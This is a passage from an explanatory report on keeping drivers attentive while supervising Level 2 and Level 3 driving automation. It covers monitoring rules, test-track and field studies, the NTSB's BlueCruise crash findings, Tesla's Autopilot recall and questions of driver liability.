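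Some drivers deliberately exploit these gaps. Koopman describes drivers who fool steering sensors with purpose-made devices or found objects, wear sunglasses to block gaze tracking, or hold a phone above the wheel. He also sees an apparent trend of people buying advanced Level 2 cars intending to use them to get home drunk. Some of them may think this is safer. He wants the monitoring system to detect impairment and disable the automation. Detecting impairment is harder than spotting a phone, because a drunk driver may have both hands on the wheel and both eyes on the road.

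Using several sensors makes cheating harder, since a weight on the wheel won't fool a camera. IIHS recommends combining a driver-facing camera with measures such as the driver's own steering adjustments and how quickly they respond to reminders. Response time is useful because it tests the driver instead of only watching them.

But extra sensors help much less with a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), the main international rule for Level 2 systems, states in its introduction that driver monitoring cannot yet directly assess cognitive disengagement. ISO mentions one indirect sign. In simulator experiments, drivers who were thinking about something else seemed to check their mirrors and instruments less often. A car could monitor how often the driver makes these checks, but an attentive driver on an empty motorway also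 has little reason to keep checking the mirrors.

Nobody knows how many Level 2 crashes mind wandering causes. ISO cites a study of people in hospital after crashes, in which mind wandering contributed to 17 per cent of crashes where the patient was at fault and 9 per cent where the patient was not. The study relied on the patients' memories and could not show how often their minds wandered on trips without a crash. ISO found no direct evidence that mind wandering during Level 2 driving reduces safety.

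A driver may also see a hazard and wait for the car to deal with it. ISO describes a test-track experiment in which 21 of 76 participants hit an obstacle while their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had trusted the car to avoid it. These drivers were available and at least visually engaged, but they did not intend to intervene until it was too late. They were already looking at the road, so telling them to do so would not have helped. They needed a better idea of what the car could do.

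More revealing sensors also collect more private information. According to Centrum.cz, the European distraction warning must not rely on biometric data that would identify the driver, and it must work as a closed system that keeps only the data it needs. Those limits suit a simple gaze warning, but they would be hard to reconcile with a car that learned one person's habits over several months.

### A formal model of alerts and speed

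A car that sounds an alarm at every glance away from the road will annoy its driver, who may start ignoring the alarm or stop using the feature. If the car waits before sounding the alarm, the driver stays inattentive for longer. Slowing down reduces the danger but lengthens the journey. In *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021) turned this trade-off into a mathematical problem. They designed their model for Level 3 lane keeping and hope to extend it to Level 2.

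The model describes the situation at any moment with three quantities:

- *l*, the driver's attentiveness level, from 0 for fully attentive up to *n* − 1 for inattentive
- *a*, a list showing which of the car's *m* alerts are on, with 1 for on and 0 for off
- *v*, one of *q* speed levels

It then assigns a nuisance score to each combination of alerts, a progress score to each speed, and a risk score to each pairing of attentiveness and speed. The model also requires the rates at which drivers move between attentiveness levels under each combination of alerts and speed. From these inputs, a computer can calculate the total nuisance, progress and risk that a given set of responses would produce over a journey.

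A small invented example shows how it works. Let there be two attentiveness levels, one alert and two speeds, 120 and 90 km/h. The driver stays attentive for 5 minutes on average before a lapse. Without an alert a lapse lasts 60 seconds on average, and with one it lasts 10. The share of time that the driver is inattentive is

*average lapse ÷ (average attentive stretch + average lapse)*

Without an alert, lapses take up 60 ÷ 360 of the driving time, or 10 minutes in every hour. With an alert, they take up 10 ÷ 310, or about 1.9 minutes. The assumed risk is 1 unit an hour while the driver is attentive. During a lapse, it is 20 units an hour at 120 km/h and 10 at 90 km/h. In this example, the car detects each lapse at once, then turns off the alert and returns to 120 km/h as soon as the lapse ends.

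| Response to a lapse | Risk per hour | Minutes of alert per hour | Distance per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4.2 | 0 | 120 km |
| Slow down silently | 2.5 | 0 | 115 km |
| Sound the alert at full speed | 1.6 | 1.9 | 120 km |
| Sound the alert and slow down | 1.3 | 1.9 | 119 km |

The third row's risk, for instance, is 1 × 300/310 + 20 × 10/310, which comes to about 1.6.

Each of these responses is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that you cannot improve on it in one respect without doing worse in another. A manufacturer or regulator can use the model to rule out bad designs, such as an equally annoying alert that took 20 seconds to work, which would produce more risk and more nuisance than the 10-second one with no gain in distance. But they must judge for themselves how much annoyance a given reduction in risk is worth. The choice looks easy on these numbers, because slowing down as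 well as sounding the alert cuts the risk by a fifth and reduces the distance travelled by only about a kilometre an hour.

The results depend heavily on how drivers respond. If drivers got so used to the alert that a lapse lasted 30 seconds instead of 10, the alert would sound for about 5.5 minutes an hour. Using it at full speed would then leave a risk of 2.7, slightly worse than slowing down silently. This is a good reason to include a safer motion profile, since its benefit does not depend on the driver noticing anything.

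Calinescu and colleagues analysed a larger case with three attentiveness levels, two alerts and two speeds. The car can choose among eight combinations of alerts and speed in each of the 16 situations where the driver is less than fully attentive, which gives 8^16, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers. Their software took 99 seconds on a small desktop computer to search for the best trade-offs for a four-hour drive. Their controller also runs on a timer, so it can try another alert if the first does not work.

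The search needs realistic rates for how quickly drivers gain and lose attention, which Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge are hard to determine. They found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. They call their controller "formally verified", which means that the calculations are right for the model, but real drivers may behave differently from the model.

The car must also estimate the driver's attentiveness correctly. The design includes a neural network called DeepTake, which uses readings from eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch to predict whether the driver would respond to a takeover request, how soon and how well. These predictions were 96, 93 and 83 per cent accurate, respectively. Calinescu and colleagues consider this good enough because a Level 3 car can bring itself safely to a stop if the prediction is wrong. A Level 2 car is not guaranteed to be able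 to do this. If it mistook an inattentive driver for an attentive one, the controller would switch off the alerts and return to normal speed.

They also suggest tailoring the controller to each driver, using data from a black box in the car. This could reduce needless alerts for people who respond quickly. It would also create a long record of each driver's attention, which insurers and opposing lawyers would probably want to obtain.

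### Acting before attention lapses

The control loop described so far waits for a lapse and then reacts. Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter (2018), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, found that carmakers relied mostly on this kind of reaction, along with instructions and warnings. They grouped the alternatives into six areas:

- *Avoid the supervising role.* A manufacturer could skip Level 2 altogether. Banks and colleagues (2018), who analysed video of people using Tesla's Autopilot on the road, suggested that a person should either be driving or not be driving.
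- *Reduce the time spent supervising.* The car could hand back control at intervals so that the person keeps driving for part of the trip.
- *Change how the role feels.* The driver and the car could steer together. Norman (2007) went further and proposed a car that is under precise control but feels loose and wobbly, so that the driver takes more care.
- *Train or reward the driver.* In one simulated system, drivers earned and spent virtual currency when they changed lanes, which encouraged them to cooperate with other traffic.
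- *Support the driver's understanding.* Clear displays can show what the automation is doing and when it is likely to fail.
- *Use the surroundings.* A car could show how it relates to the traffic nearby instead of reporting only its own status. In a simulator study by Price and colleagues (2016), the car kept less tightly to the centre of its lane when it was less capable, and drivers adjusted their trust to match.

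Cabrall and colleagues then checked which areas appeared in the recommendations of influential studies from several fields. Around 70 per cent or more of the studies addressed the driver's understanding or the surroundings, and about half addressed supervision time or training. Fewer than 20 per cent addressed how the supervising role feels, and fewer than 5 per cent recommended avoiding the role. The last figure is only weak support for Level 2, because researchers who study how to help supervisors have usually already accepted that people will supervise.

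Handing back control at intervals has its own difficulties. Scallen and colleagues (1995) switched people between manual and automated control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder. In a driving simulator, Merat and colleagues (2014) compared a fixed schedule with a system that gave back control when the driver had been looking away for too long. Drivers controlled the car better with the fixed schedule, as might be expected, since the other system handed over control when they were least ready. The same problem affects any alert sequence that ends by telling an inattentive driver to take the wheel.

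IIHS wants drivers to share the steering throughout. Lane centring should allow the driver to make small corrections and stay on when they do. The wheel should give little feedback near the middle of the lane and push back more firmly as the car drifts towards the edge of the road or an occupied lane. In 2020 Tesla's Autopilot cancelled lane centring when the driver made a minor adjustment, which discouraged people from sharing the steering.

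IIHS also recommends that Level 2 cars not change lanes or overtake without the driver's input, even if they could do so safely most of the time. A driver who has to check the next lane and steer into it knows what is there, but one who only flicks a lever may not look. Following this recommendation makes the car less convenient, and several manufacturers have done the opposite. Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021) warn in *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*, the journal version of the recommendations, that adopting only some of them could make inattention more dangerous.

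A car can also prompt the driver to pay attention ahead of a difficult stretch of road, before it needs help. Lu's request to monitor, for example, told drivers to watch the road as they approached a zebra crossing. This approach suits places that a map or long-range sensor can identify in advance, such as junctions and roadworks, but not faults the car has not detected.

In *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA*, Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues (2022) matched the warning to what the driver was doing. Their simulated car had Level 3 automation, so drivers could lawfully look away from the road. About 40 seconds before a takeover request, drivers playing a phone game received a text message, those watching a film felt the seat vibrate, those reading a book heard a spoken warning, and those chatting to a passenger saw a message projected on the windscreen. In the comparison drive, everyone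 got a spoken or other audible warning, whatever they were doing.

The 19 participants whose data the researchers analysed took over faster and strayed less from their lane with the matched warnings. Most also found them gentler, though four called them disruptive, too pressuring or urgent. Putting the warning where the person is already looking is sensible, but the experimenters knew when each takeover request would come, and a real car often will not have 40 seconds' notice. It would also have to monitor its occupants' activities and access the driver's phone, which many people might refuse.

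In its *AttDrive* project, the Austrian university IT:U plans to use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to find when a particular driver is most receptive to a prompt from the car. Generative AI would then help the driver switch between tasks, for instance by producing a picture of the driving scene or a summary of an article they had put down. IT:U plans to test these ideas in driving simulators.

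Better timing could reduce both nuisance and missed prompts. But the article summaries make sense only at Level 3, because a Level 2 driver should not have been reading. A generated picture of the road would have to be accurate, and a driver studying it would not be watching the traffic.

### UN Regulation 171 and the ISO specification

UN Regulation 171, whose original version took effect in September 2024, makes much of the control loop a legal requirement in countries that apply it. It covers driver control assistance systems, the UN's term for Level 2 systems. The car may provide assistance only if the driver is belted into the driver's seat and the car can monitor them, so the driver cannot switch off the monitoring and keep the automation.

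The car has to check both the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, the latest permitted times for each stage are as follows, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel.

| Stage | Eyes away from the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is not looking away |
| Stronger request with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
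| Instruction to take control at once | 13 seconds | No separate deadline |
| Start of the automated safe stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

A manufacturer can start sooner or skip stages. But at 130 km/h, a car that used all the time allowed would travel 180 metres between the driver looking away and the first request, and 650 metres in total before it began the stop. The general European distraction warning has a shorter limit of 3.5 seconds at that speed, but it applies only to a defined area of the driver's view.

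A driver can extend these times further by repeatedly glancing up. A look back at the road counts only if it lasts at least 200 milliseconds. Someone who kept looking at a phone for four seconds and then glancing up for 200 milliseconds would be watching the road about 5 per cent of the time without ever reaching the five-second limit. UNECE anticipated this and requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as demanding a longer look at the road, but leaves the details to them.

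While a warning is active, the car must not begin a lane change or other manoeuvre. This is a limited version of Koopman's safer motion profile, because the warning rules do not require the car to slow down or leave a bigger gap before the final stop. A car that can propose lane changes for the driver to confirm must also be able to change lanes during an emergency stop on a motorway, so that it can reach a slower lane or the hard shoulder when that is safe.

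The lockout is weaker than the one IIHS recommends. The regulation requires it only after prolonged inattention has led to more than one safe stop, and it lasts until the driver restarts the car. A driver could therefore ignore every alert until the car began to stop, then use the system again on the same trip.

Even so, the regulation is a clear improvement on the older UN rule for hands-on systems, Regulation 79. According to ISO's summary, that rule allowed 15 seconds without hands on the wheel before a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one. The system then had to switch off within another 30 seconds. A driver who had fainted could travel for a minute, more than two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the steering assistance stopped.

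Manufacturers could already exceed that minimum. Cabrall and colleagues used owners' videos from about 2017 to time Tesla's warnings. The car beeped 15 seconds after its first visual warning. At 30 seconds it began to slow and locked the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive, and at 37 seconds it turned on its hazard lights.

ISO's specification gives engineers common terms, reviews the research and discusses how to test whether an intervention works. It sets no times or technical requirements of its own. It also describes a typical three-stage sequence in American cars as of 2025, based on experts' assessments of cars on sale, with the timing left to the manufacturer. The car first prompts the driver to look at the road. It then prompts them to put their hands on the wheel as well, and the driver has to switch the system back on afterwards. In the last stage, the car may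 brake to a stop in its lane and keep the system off until the driver next starts the car.

**Fewer hands-on requests.** The UN has since relaxed some of the original limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a first series of amendments provides for systems that skip hands-on requests and systems that start manoeuvres themselves. A notice from the United Nations (2025) made these amendments binding from 26 September 2025 on countries that apply the regulation. A further proposal from April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have clarified that cars may withhold hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

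The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objects to this direction. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) describes another set of rules that a UN working party endorsed in January 2026. They would let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere. IIHS recommended nearly the opposite in 2020.

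Supporters of hands-off driving can fairly argue that a hand on the wheel never proved attention, and that a camera is better at catching a driver with a phone. But removing the hands-on request takes away both a check on the driver and something for the driver to do. ETSC's main complaint is that the remaining safeguard is visual engagement, which a driver can satisfy by looking ahead while thinking about something else.

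## Whether attention management keeps drivers able to intervene

Reminders bring drivers' eyes back to the road, at least briefly. There is much weaker evidence that drivers who are looking will also intervene in time, and almost no direct evidence that attention management reduces crashes.

Getting a driver to look at the road does not ensure that the driver will intervene in time or that there will be fewer crashes. A supervising driver might look up from a phone when an alarm sounds, see a stopped lorry and wait for the car to brake. A researcher tracking the driver's eyes would count the alarm as a success, even if the car then hit the lorry. A test-track experiment could show whether drivers brake in time, but not much about crash rates on real roads, because a car may travel a very long way between failures.

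### Drivers who see the hazard and still hit it

The most informative experiments measured both drivers' gaze and their interventions. In *Automation expectation mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 drivers supervise very reliable automation on a test track for 30 minutes. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the driver had to avoid without help.

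The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road ahead and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) in ISO's account of the experiment crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes either. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers did not understand that they had to act.

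With only 76 drivers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 39 per cent. The test-track result also doesn't show what share of Level 2 drivers would crash on a motorway. People on a test track may be slower to step in because they assume the researchers would not let them hit anything dangerous. But these drivers had used the automation for only half an hour, which could have made them quicker to step in than an owner who has had months of trouble-free driving.

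Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, examined the responses in more detail. The analysis appears to cover the same 76 drivers, so it is not an independent replication. About a third of the drivers responded late or not at all and crashed. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed as often as those who did not, and they steered no sooner. Some of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and all of them had high trust in the automation.

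This is strong evidence that a hand on the wheel does not prove a driver is ready to intervene, at least when the hazard is straight ahead. Pipkorn notes that hands-on rules might still help in other kinds of conflict or with distracted drivers. A driver with both hands on the wheel, for example, cannot easily type a message.

It may be possible to identify drivers at risk of crashing before a hazard appears. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used recordings of 54 of the drivers to develop an algorithm to predict who would crash, and found three patterns of behaviour earlier in the drive that were linked to crashing. A car that could recognise such patterns might restrict the automation while the road was still clear. But the algorithm was fitted to 54 people who all faced the same staged hazard, so it needs testing on other drivers and other hazards.

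### Warnings that come before the hazard

Nobody crashed in Pipkorn's track tests when a takeover request came before the hazard was visible. Participants in one test dealt with the hazard much the same way after manual driving as after up to about 15 minutes of automation that they did not have to supervise.

The comparison with the supervising drivers is only suggestive, because the periods of automation were shorter and the drivers had a different role. The request also had two effects, drawing attention to the road and making it clear that the person was now driving. Pipkorn emphasises the second effect and argues that carmakers should design supervised and unsupervised systems separately, since behaviour that is dangerous in one may be harmless in the other.

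A milder warning can also help. In Lu's simulator experiment, the car asked drivers to watch the road as they approached a zebra crossing, and they took over better with these monitoring requests than without them. Each of the 41 participants drove under both conditions, so the improvement is less likely to reflect differences in driving ability. Lu prefers a request at a specific moment to a continuous display of the automation's uncertainty, because people have to watch such a display constantly and easily neglect it while doing something else.

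But if pedestrians stepped out, the participants also received a takeover request, so the experiment shows that early attention improves takeovers that follow a request. It does not show that drivers told to watch the road will intervene when the car fails without warning, as the drivers on the test track had to.

### How attention changes in ordinary use

People look at the road less when the car is driving, even if they have nothing else to do. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulator built around a real Peugeot 308. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, and the participants were given no game or film. During manual driving, participants kept their eyes mainly on the road. During automated driving, they looked for long periods at a tablet that showed the speed limit, upcoming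 events such as roadworks, and how well the car was perceiving its surroundings.

A clearer display of what the automation is doing may not make drivers better supervisors, because it also gives them a reason to look away from the road. That is acceptable at Level 3, but a Level 2 driver might be reading what the car has detected when they should be checking it against the road. Cai and colleagues measured only where people looked, so their results do not show whether the tablet helped or hindered anyone in an emergency.

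Simulator work on Level 2 driving suggests that the effect extends to what drivers do. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with the automation on than in manual driving, and came closer in time to a collision. When driving manually, most drivers acted before the hazard developed. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* describes earlier findings that drivers' gaze is more scattered in hands-off Level 2 driving and that they glance less often at the places that matter for safety. It suggests that a warning may need to direct the driver to a particular place instead of just announcing a hazard.

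Studies of everyday driving have had similar findings. In *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) reviewed the research for the British transport department and interviewed suppliers of driver monitoring systems. They concluded that drivers pay less attention with hands-on Level 2 assistance than in manual driving, and less still with hands-off assistance. They doubted that current monitoring systems could detect inattention reliably, or that British drivers would always respond properly to a prompt. They cautioned that the hands-off evidence came from North America, where drivers are more inclined to do other things while driving.

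The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summarises more of this fieldwork in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In one study of everyday driving, by Mueller and colleagues (2025), drivers using a hands-on system received a first warning for letting go of the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph.

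The warnings may work, since drivers evidently put their hands back on the wheel and carried on. A more worrying possibility is that many drivers had stopped treating the warning as a sign that they had done something wrong and were using it as a timer for when to touch the wheel. The average doesn't show which explanation is right, but in either case the warning was not teaching drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

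In an IIHS study, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. Owners in all three groups said they were more likely to do other activities while using the system than while driving manually, and believed it was safer to do so. The share who were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent across manufacturers, and the more comfortable owners reported doing more of these activities.

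These are self-reports, and people who buy different brands may differ to begin with. Still, all three groups had systems that require constant supervision, so the gap suggests that design and marketing affect what drivers expect.

### What Ford's driver monitoring missed

The NTSB's report is mainly about two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. Both cars were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-off driving on approved motorways and uses a camera to check that the driver is looking at the road. Moments before each crash, a driver ahead swerved around the stopped vehicles, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

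The cars were unlikely to avoid a crash unless the driver intervened. Above 65 mph, their cruise control was designed not to slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had not detected moving, because Ford was worried about sudden braking for signs and bridges. This limit was not in the owner's manual. Ford also told NTSB that it would not expect emergency braking systems of that generation to recognise a stationary vehicle in such conditions.

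In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane. The car had warned its driver about looking away 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it, with about 270 metres still to go. In the last five seconds the driver's eyes moved between the navigation screen and the road like this:

- screen, 1.4 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
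- screen, 1.6 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- screen, 1.0 second
- road, 0.2 seconds

The driver watched the road for one second out of five. But BlueCruise warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The system gave no further warning and recorded the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

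In Philadelphia, the monitoring failed in another way. The driver, who was impaired by alcohol, was doing about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. For the last five seconds the system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen, but an image from the driver-facing camera showed a hand holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators asked another person to sit in the same position and look at a phone at the top of the wheel. The system consistently classified this as looking at the road.

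The NTSB considers it likely that the Philadelphia driver was using a phone. The test shows that the driver could have done so without triggering a warning.

Better monitoring was already technically possible. The NTSB compares Ford's 2022 system with what Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, requires for its top ratings.

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
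|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

On NTSB's lowest estimate, the San Antonio driver would have reached a total of ten seconds looking away from the road by about five seconds before the crash, unless a two-second look at the road had restarted the count. A warning at that point might have prevented the crash, but the driver had gone back to the screen after a warning three seconds earlier. This is a good reason for a car to slow down after repeated lapses instead of just repeating the same alert.

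IIHS has tried to make such differences visible to buyers. In March 2024 it published a test procedure for Level 2 safeguards, which covers the accuracy of eye and head tracking, whether the car detects a driver holding a phone-like object, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat the safeguards. The magazine publisher Consumer Reports had begun rating Level 2 systems in 2023. According to NTSB, both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems, although they disagreed about some of the cars they had both assessed.

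A system can compare favourably with others simply because they are weak. These ratings also describe a car's safeguards, not how often its drivers crash. Neither organisation tests how adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle, which Euro NCAP began doing in 2024 at speeds of up to 130 km/h. A buyer could therefore choose a car with good driver monitoring without knowing which hazards they would have to handle themselves.

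Ford says its systems do not replace the driver's attention and judgement, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. This fairly describes how Level 2 is supposed to work, but it does not answer the complaint that the car recorded a driver as attentive when the driver had barely looked at the road.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Many more crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot are available to examine, but with less information about where each driver was looking. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Fourteen people died in these 211 crashes.

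For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. Investigators also examined drivers' reactions in 135 incidents and found that in 82 per cent, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

The drivers had nevertheless satisfied Tesla's monitoring requirements. NHTSA concluded that the warnings did not keep them engaged, and that Tesla stood out from its competitors by combining weak monitoring with few limits on where and how people could use the system.

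These figures cover only drivers who crashed and leave out those who saw a hazard and braked in time, so they cannot show how often attention management fails. NHTSA also set aside 377 of the 956 crashes because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant. The remaining cases still show a convincing pattern of avoidable crashes.

Confusion about what the car was doing played a larger part in some crashes than inattention did. In 111 cases, the driver appeared to have accidentally turned off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. Investigators examined 55 of these closely, and in 43 the car crashed within five seconds. Such a driver may be looking straight ahead with a hand on the wheel, wrongly believing that the car is still steering. A clear signal that the automatic steering had stopped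 might help in this situation, but a gaze alert would not.

Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 that covered about two million vehicles. The remedy was a software update, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides into five parts:

- larger attention warnings, placed higher on the screen in some models
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- stricter attention requirements near traffic controls away from motorways
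- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings
- an optional setting that made steering and cruise control switch off together

The changes addressed several weaknesses, but NHTSA soon had doubts about them. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Drivers had to find the optional setting in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. Koopman told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

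In April 2024, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the remedy was adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update, nine of them frontal.

The 20 crashes that NHTSA counted in the four months or so after the recall show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they cannot show how much it helped. A crude comparison looks favourable, since NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or 18 a month. But the later count was preliminary, cars installed the update at different times, and the agency was still asking Tesla how many miles they had driven with and without it.

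### Why crash rates are hard to measure

To find out whether attention management reduces crashes, researchers would need to compare crashes per mile for similar cars and drivers on similar roads, before and after a change in the monitoring. The data on both crashes and miles driven are poor.

Manufacturers do not hear about every crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. Tesla's remote reporting mostly picks up crashes in which an airbag or a similar device deploys. According to NHTSA, that happens in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. A company with better reporting can therefore look more dangerous than one that misses more of its crashes.

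The records from a known crash may also be incomplete. One of the San Antonio car's main modules did not record the crash, and investigators needed Ford's help to find out whether BlueCruise had been on in either car. The NTSB wants American rules to require Level 2 cars to record when the system was on, which alerts it gave and any faults. Since 2022, new models in the European Union have had to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

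The information NHTSA requested from Tesla would make a better study possible. It included weekly mileage with and without the recall update, the number of hands-on-wheel warnings and any evidence that Tesla had tried the changes on human participants. If regulators routinely asked for this information before approving a remedy, they would not have to wait for more crashes to find out whether the remedy worked.

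### When better automation makes supervision worse

Sceptics of attention management therefore have a serious argument. If people can look at a hazard without preparing to act, and become more complacent as the automation improves, drivers monitored by better cameras will face forward and still crash.

The argument becomes clearer with a little arithmetic. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, point out that the overall failure rate depends on the automation and the supervisor together. For failures that would cause a crash if nobody acted,

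*crashes per mile = failures per mile × share of failures that the driver misses*

Suppose a car's automation fails once every 1,000 miles, and its wary driver misses 1 per cent of the failures. The car will crash once every 100,000 miles. An improved version fails only once every 10,000 miles, but its driver has come to trust it and misses 28 per cent of the failures, the share of drivers on the test track who crashed while looking at the object. The improved car will crash about once every 36,000 miles, almost three times as often as the original.

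The numbers are invented, apart from the borrowed 28 per cent. The argument has a limit, because a driver can at worst miss every failure. If the car failed only once every million miles, it would be safer than the first version even with the driver asleep. Better automation is dangerous when drivers' readiness falls faster than the failure rate. This is most likely in the middle range, where the car is reliable enough for drivers to trust but still needs supervision.

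Evidence that readiness falls comes from several sources of uneven quality. Gerling Konrad and colleagues recorded seven people supervising a vehicle over 25 laps of a route in Sydney, and reported that their attention declined as they became used to it. They rated attention as low in 10 of the 25 laps. But the sample was tiny, they measured head direction instead of eye direction, and their sorting method would have divided the laps into two groups whatever the drivers did.

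A field study by Reagan and colleagues (2025) is more relevant to cars that people can buy. According to the NTSB, drivers in the study did considerably more unrelated tasks with a newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with an earlier system from the same manufacturer. The sceptics would predict this, although drivers who do more unrelated tasks do not necessarily miss more hazards.

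Gaze monitoring is still useful despite this argument. Most of the supervising drivers on the test track avoided the object, which would have been very hard without seeing it. The San Antonio driver might have avoided the Honda after looking properly at the road. Drivers need to watch the road to deal with most hazards, so a car that makes them watch it removes one cause of crashes. It does not prevent crashes in which the driver sees the hazard but expects the car to deal with it.

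### Changing what drivers expect

One reply is that attention management can also shape drivers' expectations. Telling drivers about the car's limits is evidently not enough, since the test-track drivers had received explicit instructions. The NTSB likewise found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in the BlueCruise crashes.

Shared steering, which IIHS recommends, might do more than instructions to keep drivers able to intervene. NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that yield more readily to the driver's steering. These systems keep the car less precisely centred in its lane, and drivers stay more engaged, partly because they can feel that the automation is imperfect. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel, which is another reason to be cautious about hands-off driving.

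It is less clear that shared steering would have helped the drivers who hit the stationary car or the rubbish bag. Koopman argues that people learn which particular features to distrust. A slightly loose lane-keeping system may therefore teach drivers to watch the steering but keep trusting the brakes. Researchers could test this by repeating the test-track hazard with two groups, one using precise steering and the other sharing the steering with the car, and counting how many in each group intervene. Ideally, the drivers would have used their systems for weeks beforehand. Shared steering is a promising way to keep drivers engaged, but it has not yet been shown to make them brake for a stopped car.

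The other reply is to avoid the supervisory role. Victor and colleagues suggest that designers either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car is only assisting someone who is actively driving. The first option requires a car that can deal with hazards itself until a person has taken over. Such cars are more expensive and have so far sold badly. For the second, a manufacturer could have the person steer, with emergency braking and lane warnings as a backup.

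The NTSB does not go that far. It wants American regulators to require better driver monitoring and to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. The speed limits may be the most useful measure for drivers' expectations. A BlueCruise driver could repeatedly watch the car slow for stopped traffic below 65 mph, but nothing in ordinary driving would reveal that the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles above that speed. Limiting hands-off driving to speeds at which the car responds to such hazards would remove one failure that drivers have little chance of expecting, though it would not solve the problem of supervision.

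## When a supervising driver can be blamed

A supervising driver may get no takeover request before a crash, so a rule that protects drivers for ten seconds after a request often doesn't help. It is fair to blame supervising drivers if they had a real chance to see the danger and prevent the crash. Whether they had that chance depends on the car as well as the driver, because the car's design affects how closely people watch it and how much time they have to react when it fails.

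### Widen and Koopman's rules for supervisors

Koopman says on the Center for Auto Safety's podcast that in the United States, the driver currently bears the entire duty of care at Level 2. A driver who thinks the automation caused the crash has to prove that the car was defective. Widen adds that this suits manufacturers, because there is always a person in the car to take the liability.

Widen and Koopman's supervisory mode would cover any car in which the computer steers but a person still has some part in keeping it safe, which includes both Level 2 and Level 3. The manufacturer would be responsible for the computer driver's negligence. The person could also be at fault, but Koopman's summary of the scheme adds two rules to keep them from becoming a scapegoat. The car must monitor the driver effectively, and the driver must intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know to do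 so.

How well a car must monitor its driver depends on what the driver is expected to do. On the podcast, Koopman says that a car whose driver may watch a film has to allow time for them to stop watching. If the driver is instead expected to notice a broken-down fire engine with three seconds to spare, the car should track their gaze and make sure they are looking at the fire engine. In effect, this makes active attention management a condition for blaming the driver.

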